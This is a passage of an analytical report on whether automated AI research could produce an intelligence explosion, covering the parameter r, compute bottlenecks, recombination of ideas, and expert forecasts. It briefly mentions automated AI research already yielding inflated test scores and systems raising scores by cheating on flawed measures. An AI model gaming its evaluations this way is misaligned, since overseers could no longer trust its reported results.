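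In the first example, one AI researcher writes a paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling requires six papers and the third requires 18, they take 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes 1.5 months, and if the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, all later doublings happen within eight months of the start. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work required for each doubling is less than twice the work required for the previous one.

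Eth and Davidson express this with a number *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort ever spent doubles. If *S* is the level of software and *E* the total effort, *S* is proportional to *E*^*r*. The condition then follows in four steps:

1. For *S* to double, *E* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much new effort as the last.
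3. Because AI does the research, twice the software supplies twice the effort per day.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*)/2, or 2^(1/*r* − 1), times as long as the last.

The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| *r* | Each doubling, relative to the last | First four doublings, in days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.63 | 30, 19, 12, 8 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 30, 24, 19, 15 |
| 1 | 1 | 30, 30, 30, 30 |
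| 0.7 | 1.35 | 30, 40, 54, 73 |

At *r* = 1.5, the formula fits infinitely many doublings into about 145 days. That can't happen, because there is a limit to what software can achieve on a given set of chips, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches it. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first fully automated researchers.

Even when *r* is below 1, automation can begin with a burst of fast progress. At *r* = 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first ten months but only about fourfold in the whole second year. A year of very fast progress would therefore not show that progress compounds.

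### Estimates of *r*

Researchers can estimate *r* from human research by dividing the time in which effort doubles by the time in which efficiency doubles. If effort doubles every 12 months and efficiency every eight, *r* is 1.5. Eth and Davidson collected these estimates, all but the last from Epoch AI:

| Area | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed to learn a task) | 1.6 |
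| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They consider image recognition the most relevant of these to modern AI, but its estimate ranges from 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both outcomes. The measure of effort was the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning, regardless of how good they were. The estimate also concerns the cost of training a system, but the number of AI researchers a laboratory can run depends on the cost of running one.

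The estimate of *r* depends just as much on how efficiency is measured. Epoch AI found that the computing power needed to train an image recogniser halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022. OpenAI had earlier found a halving time of 16 months for 2012 to 2019. An *r* of 1.4 with a nine-month halving time implies that effort doubled about every 13 months. With the same growth in effort, OpenAI's figure would put *r* at about 0.8, which implies a slowdown instead of an explosion.

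The figure for algorithms in general is weaker still. It comes from dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates, few of whom work on algorithms. Nearly half of the algorithm families in that data barely improved.

Eth and Davidson then adjust for things the estimates leave out. They allow up to a doubling for gains made after the main training, which multiply the gains from better training, and possibly another doubling for new abilities. This raises their best guess to between 1 and 4, which they then cut to between 0.5 and 2, a range with 1 in the middle, because fixed hardware would limit experiments. Both the increase and the cut are judgements. They give a 30 to 60% chance that full automation would lead to an explosion if hardware stayed constant and people did not prevent it.

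In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) arrives at a much lower figure. He calculates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which puts it at 0.1 to 0.2 on a scale where 1 is the threshold. Naam still expects very rapid progress, and he calls for better data.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

The historical estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress attributed to their ideas may have come from the extra experiments they could run. An automated laboratory with a fixed number of chips would do far more thinking but have no more hardware to test its ideas on.

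Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution. Let *L* be the amount of thinking and *C* the computing power for experiments, both starting at 1. If they matter equally, a common formula for research output is

(½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes √*L* × √*C*. The table keeps *C* at 1.

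| Thinking | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 1 | Output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output can never exceed 2, however much the AI systems think. This resembles Weitzman's result that extra candidate ideas add almost nothing once testing is the constraint. Under this limit, progress cannot keep accelerating at any value of *r*.

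With an elasticity of 1, doubling the amount of thinking multiplies output by only 1.41. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/*r* − 1/2) times as long as the last, so progress speeds up only if *r* is above 2. Eth and Davidson make an adjustment of the same size for fixed hardware, lowering their range for *r* from 1–4 to 0.5–2.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing power. Thinking could replace computing power in their baseline model, but progress required both in a second model that accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. Four companies are a small sample, and the data end before AI agents did much of the research.

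Eth and Davidson offer several replies to the objection. The most direct is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given size, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at that size. This helps as long as experiments at that size remain informative. Eth and Davidson acknowledge that if the best models keep growing and laboratories have to test ideas on models nearly as large, the larger tests will use up the savings.

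They also expect AI researchers to extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But predicting how a known design will perform at a larger scale is easier than predicting which of many new designs will perform best at that scale. Researchers relying on small tests would have badly underrated the transformer.

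More thought can also help researchers choose better experiments, as Claude Opus 5.5's efficiency in TasteVal suggests. But better choices may save computing power without raising the level at which a project stops improving.

Finally, a laboratory short of chips could work on things that need few of them, such as prompts and the software that lets a model use tools. It might even develop a kind of AI that needs little training, though Eth and Davidson mention this possibility without evidence that it would work.

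### Training time and new chips

Training a new model can take months, which limits how quickly one generation can build the next. If the first training run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, an endless series of runs would take 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 months in total. At 75%, the total would be eight months. Acceleration can therefore continue if the laboratory uses some of its efficiency gains to shorten training, though that leaves less for improving the models.

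*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) makes the role of this delay more precise. The formula for *r* above 1 implies that growth reaches infinity in finite time, but this can happen only if the time around the feedback loop rapidly approaches zero. Otherwise growth can still be faster than exponential. For example, suppose each generation takes a month, and the first improves the software twofold, the second fourfold, the third eightfold, and so on. After six months there have been 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 doublings, a two-million-fold improvement, without any vertical asymptote. The difference is important mathematically, but growth this fast would still be hard to prepare for.

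Hardware would not stay constant either. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a second loop in which more chips run more AI workers, who earn more revenue, which pays for more chips. It describes the evidence for this loop as stronger than the evidence for the software loop. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies of a model, whereas nobody knows how much effort the next doubling of software will take. But factories take time to build, so the chip loop would probably be slower.

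### How *r* depends on the supply of parts

The models of recombination show what would make *r* high or low. If every test uses the same resources and only the best result counts, a thin tail makes *r* very low. With exponentially distributed results, *r* is about 0.07 by the millionth test, because doubling the number of tests raises the best result by only 5%. A Pareto tail with an exponent of 2 gives *r* = 0.5. In the simplest case of Jones's model, where researchers spend resources only on evaluating ingredients, *r* is exactly 1 with an exponential tail and 0.5 with a normal one.

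AI research has an advantage over these models because many improvements multiply instead of replacing each other. A better data filter and a better design can each make training 10% more efficient, for a total gain of 21%.

Suppose a field has 100 techniques, which form 4,950 pairs. If one pair in 100 works and each success adds 10% to efficiency, testing every pair yields about 50 successes and makes the software more than 100 times as efficient. Each doubling of efficiency takes about seven successes, or about 730 tests. It also doubles the number of AI researchers, so the next 730 tests take half as long. When the pairs run out, *r* falls immediately to zero.

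If the 50 successes can themselves be combined, they form 6,225 new pairs with each other and with the old techniques. At the same success rate, these pairs yield about 62 more successes, and the search continues. In practice, researchers try the most promising combinations first, so *r* would decline gradually if the stock of techniques were fixed. An accurate value of *r* from the past few years could therefore be of little use for predicting the next few.

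Eth and Davidson point out that some algorithms work only above a certain scale, so each increase in computing power gave researchers a new set of easy discoveries. If hardware stayed fixed, that supply would stop. An automated laboratory would then depend on turning its own results into new parts to recombine, or on inventing new concepts.

In the September discussion *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten answered that it depends on how far the current recipe, a transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the gap is large, an automated laboratory could use up the improvements to the current recipe without finding a better one.

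### Patel's comparison with mathematics

In his essay of November 13, 2026, Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI already excels at. Both offer many problems with measurable answers. Both also reward connecting ideas from neighbouring fields and persistence, since a system can keep trying long after a person would give up.

He thinks AI research is a more favourable case than mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, and they care about most conjectures mainly because working on them may lead to new theory. An AI laboratory wants a training method that works and doesn't much mind whether anyone can explain it. Trying one possible improvement after another would therefore be far more valuable in machine learning than working through random conjectures is in mathematics.

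Patel also cites signs that laboratories already rely heavily on AI. The heaviest 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much the laboratories use AI, but not how much faster research goes as a result or whether each gain makes the next one easier.

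The comparison is weakest on the cost of failure. A success rate of about 9%, like that of OpenAI's model on open mathematical problems, is excellent when a failed attempt takes a few hours of computation, but a laboratory could not afford for about 91% of its full-scale training runs to fail. Patel's argument works best for improvements that small experiments can reliably identify.

### Ord's objection

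In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that proving theorems is only part of mathematics. He sees very little evidence that AI systems can "ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematical enquiry".

Ord's argument begins with the number of possible questions. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^136 strings of 80 characters, far more than there are particles in the observable universe. Only some are meaningful statements, but even a machine that could prove any true statement in a microsecond would not have time to try them all. Recognising good questions would not be enough, because the machine would still have to look at all the bad ones. Mathematicians somehow arrive at good questions without generating most of the bad ones. Ord knows of no good benchmark for that skill, and so of no good reward for training it.

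He adds that a question contains most of the information in its answer. A yes-or-no question contains only one bit less information than the theorem that settles it. So a person who gives a system a famous conjecture has already supplied much of the discovery, as the guide does in Priced Guidance.

Ord considers the creation of new fields the most important work in the history of mathematics. In his view, proving theorems within one field soon brings diminishing returns, and new fields open up more to discover. In this report's terms, conceptual invention supplies new parts to recombine. But one of his examples blurs the distinction between invention and recombination. He writes that someone could have explained the main ideas of higher-dimensional and curved geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet people took another two thousand years to think of them. If Euclid already had everything he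 needed to understand those ideas, the difficulty may have been choosing the right step, as in the hardest cases of recombination.

Patel replies that AI systems solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord says they lack. That result shows how much a system can do with questions that people supply, but it doesn't show that people will keep finding good ones. His stronger reply is that AI laboratories already know their main question, which is how to make models better. They still have to find smaller questions that lead to an answer. The agents that wrote papers for Kirgis and colleagues had trouble with this because they abandoned promising ideas after weak tests.

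In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, Ord said that progress could be explosive if AI research consists mainly of hill climbing, which means making small changes and keeping those that help. It would be slower if the research depends on rare creative ideas. His examples of such ideas are connectionism, the idea of building intelligence from networks of simple units, and the idea that intelligence is a form of compression. The transformer suggests that large gains can come from combining published techniques, but researchers developed it in a field that connectionism had already created.

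Nathan Lambert's view in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026) is closer to Ord's. He expects models to become superhuman at engineering large training systems within a few years, which will make experiments much easier. He doesn't expect this to make the models dramatically different in nature, and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable as execution gets easier.

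### Wu's objection

Cindy Wu objected that Patel had assumed away the problem of choosing what to measure. A laboratory first has to turn a vague aim, such as good judgement, into a score that a system can't raise by cheating. Wu called this "most of the game of making AGI" (artificial general intelligence) and said that mistakes are hard to fix later.

In a discussion published on November 24, Patel replied that good measures already exist. For imitation training, a laboratory can measure how well a model predicts text held out of its training data. More general tests include how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen and how many open mathematical problems it solves. He also argued that better learning methods tend to be general. Researchers developed the transformer for translation, but it also worked for writing and images. They first developed reasoning models on school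 mathematics and simple programming, and the methods then proved useful elsewhere.

This is a good answer for improvements to general learning methods, because a real improvement should raise scores on several unrelated tests. It is less convincing for skills without a good test. For instance, a model that predicts text well may not be able to tell when an experiment has answered a question.

Searching harder also makes a flawed measure more harmful. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 changes whose true effects have a standard deviation of one point, and the score adds random error of the same size. The winner will appear to be about 4.6 points better than average, but its true advantage will be about 2.3 points. Repeating the test would expose this error, but it would not help if the score consistently rewarded the wrong thing, which is Wu's concern. The inflated scores in Epoch AI's test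 show that automated AI research already has problems of this kind.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, raised a related difficulty in the September discussion. Research is held back by whatever the models do worst, which may be judgement or checking their own work. A model that writes far more code than a person therefore doesn't make its user 100 times as productive.

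### What the forecasts predict

In a note for METR (2026), two researchers warn that people define recursive self-improvement in very different ways. The milestones in forecasts also have very different definitions. For example, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a Superhuman AI Researcher. It defines this milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. The milestone does not require AI to be better than people at law or management.

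| Forecaster and date | What would happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel, April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming it happens this century |
| Toby Ord, July 2026 | AI could take over the world if it wanted to, and science and technology advance at least twice as fast as before | Median of 2038 |
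| AI Futures Project, November 10, 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 13, 2026 | AI is "as good as the best humans at AI research" | A couple of years away, possibly a couple of months |
| Dwarkesh Patel, November 13, 2026 | AI is at least as good as the best human experts in every field | By 2030, plausibly in 2027 |
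| Zvi Mowshowitz, November 18, 2026 | A Superhuman AI Researcher arrives | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 27, 2026 | AI fully automates the AI research process | "Slightly more likely than not in 2027" |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, November 27, 2026 | An intelligence explosion produces "AIs more competent than any human expert" | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 27, 2026 | The same | Around 20% before 2029 |
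| Ege Erdil, November 27, 2026 | "Full automation" | Median of 2040 |

The panel's dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Superforecasters are people with a strong record of prediction. The forecasts by Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, come from *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). The 20% is Patel's summary of Erdil's forecast. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years, which runs almost to the end of 2029, so his estimate for the period before 2029 may be lower.

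Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he still gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all thought 2027 likely after METR's assessment of Anthropic. That assessment is real evidence of acceleration, but it covers one company and doesn't measure *r*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but worries that some people are overreacting.

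The panel answered before AI systems disproved the unit-distance conjecture or solved any Millennium Prize problem. Its dates may also be too late. Williams (2026) recalls in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025. A scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 has held up better. But neither example concerns how fast AI research would progress after people stopped doing it.

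### What the forecasters disagree about

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mostly about computing power. Erdil attributes the disagreement to their views on the "software-only singularity", in which AI systems use fixed chips and roughly fixed outside data so much more efficiently that progress keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. Whether this can happen depends on the value of *r* with constant hardware and on how far thinking can replace experiments. Someone could expect recombination to supply plenty of good ideas and still agree with Erdil, because the laboratory may be unable to test them fast enough.

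Patel and Ord disagree about recombination. Patel expects persistence and connections between existing ideas to be enough for AI research, while Ord thinks progress may need rare ideas of a kind that AI systems have not yet shown they can produce. O'Neill's question about the current recipe and Lambert's doubts also concern recombination. More chips would help a system search through combinations of existing ideas but might not help it find a new concept. Wu's objection is about verifiers and would remain even if ideas and chips were plentiful.

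Deployment accounts for some of the gap between the earliest and latest dates. The panel's milestone covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and many of these have no quick test of good work. Ord told Wiblin that a superintelligence trained in a data centre might resemble a very bright graduate who has never held a job. He said it could still lack knowledge of a particular company, the trust of colleagues and experience of events that have not happened yet. He guesses that it could take six months to 20 years to reach senior-level performance, depending on the job. An automated AI laboratory would avoid much of this delay, because its systems would work on software inside the company that built them.
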